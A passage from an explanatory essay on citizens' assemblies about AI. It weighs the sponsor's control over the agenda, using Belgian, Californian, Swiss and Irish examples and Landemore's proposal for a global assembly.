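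The hardest objection to answer is that the sponsor controls the agenda. Belgium's foreign ministry chose the subject of the Belgian panel and said that organising it was "entirely in the hands" of the ministry (Belgium's FPS Foreign Affairs). The consultancy Missions Publiques helped to run both that panel and the one on virtual worlds, and according to Petit and Oleart it had lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology. An oversight committee met four times during the Belgian panel, but such a committee starts work after the sponsor has chosen the question. A California bill, AB 2103, would let a state official choose the topics, bar outside funders from doing so, and require a yearly report on who took part and what became of earlier advice, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The reporting duty may be the most useful part, because it would show when advice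 had been ignored.

Other organisers have tried to do without a government. In 2025 two Swiss universities held a four-day assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, according to the EPFL AI Center. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Landemore, proposes a global assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, on how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI. Independence removes the sponsor's control over the question, but it also means that no official has promised to respond. Ireland may take the opposite course. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. The Irish state would choose the question, but previous Irish assemblies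 have led to referendums, including the 2018 vote that ended the constitutional ban on abortion.
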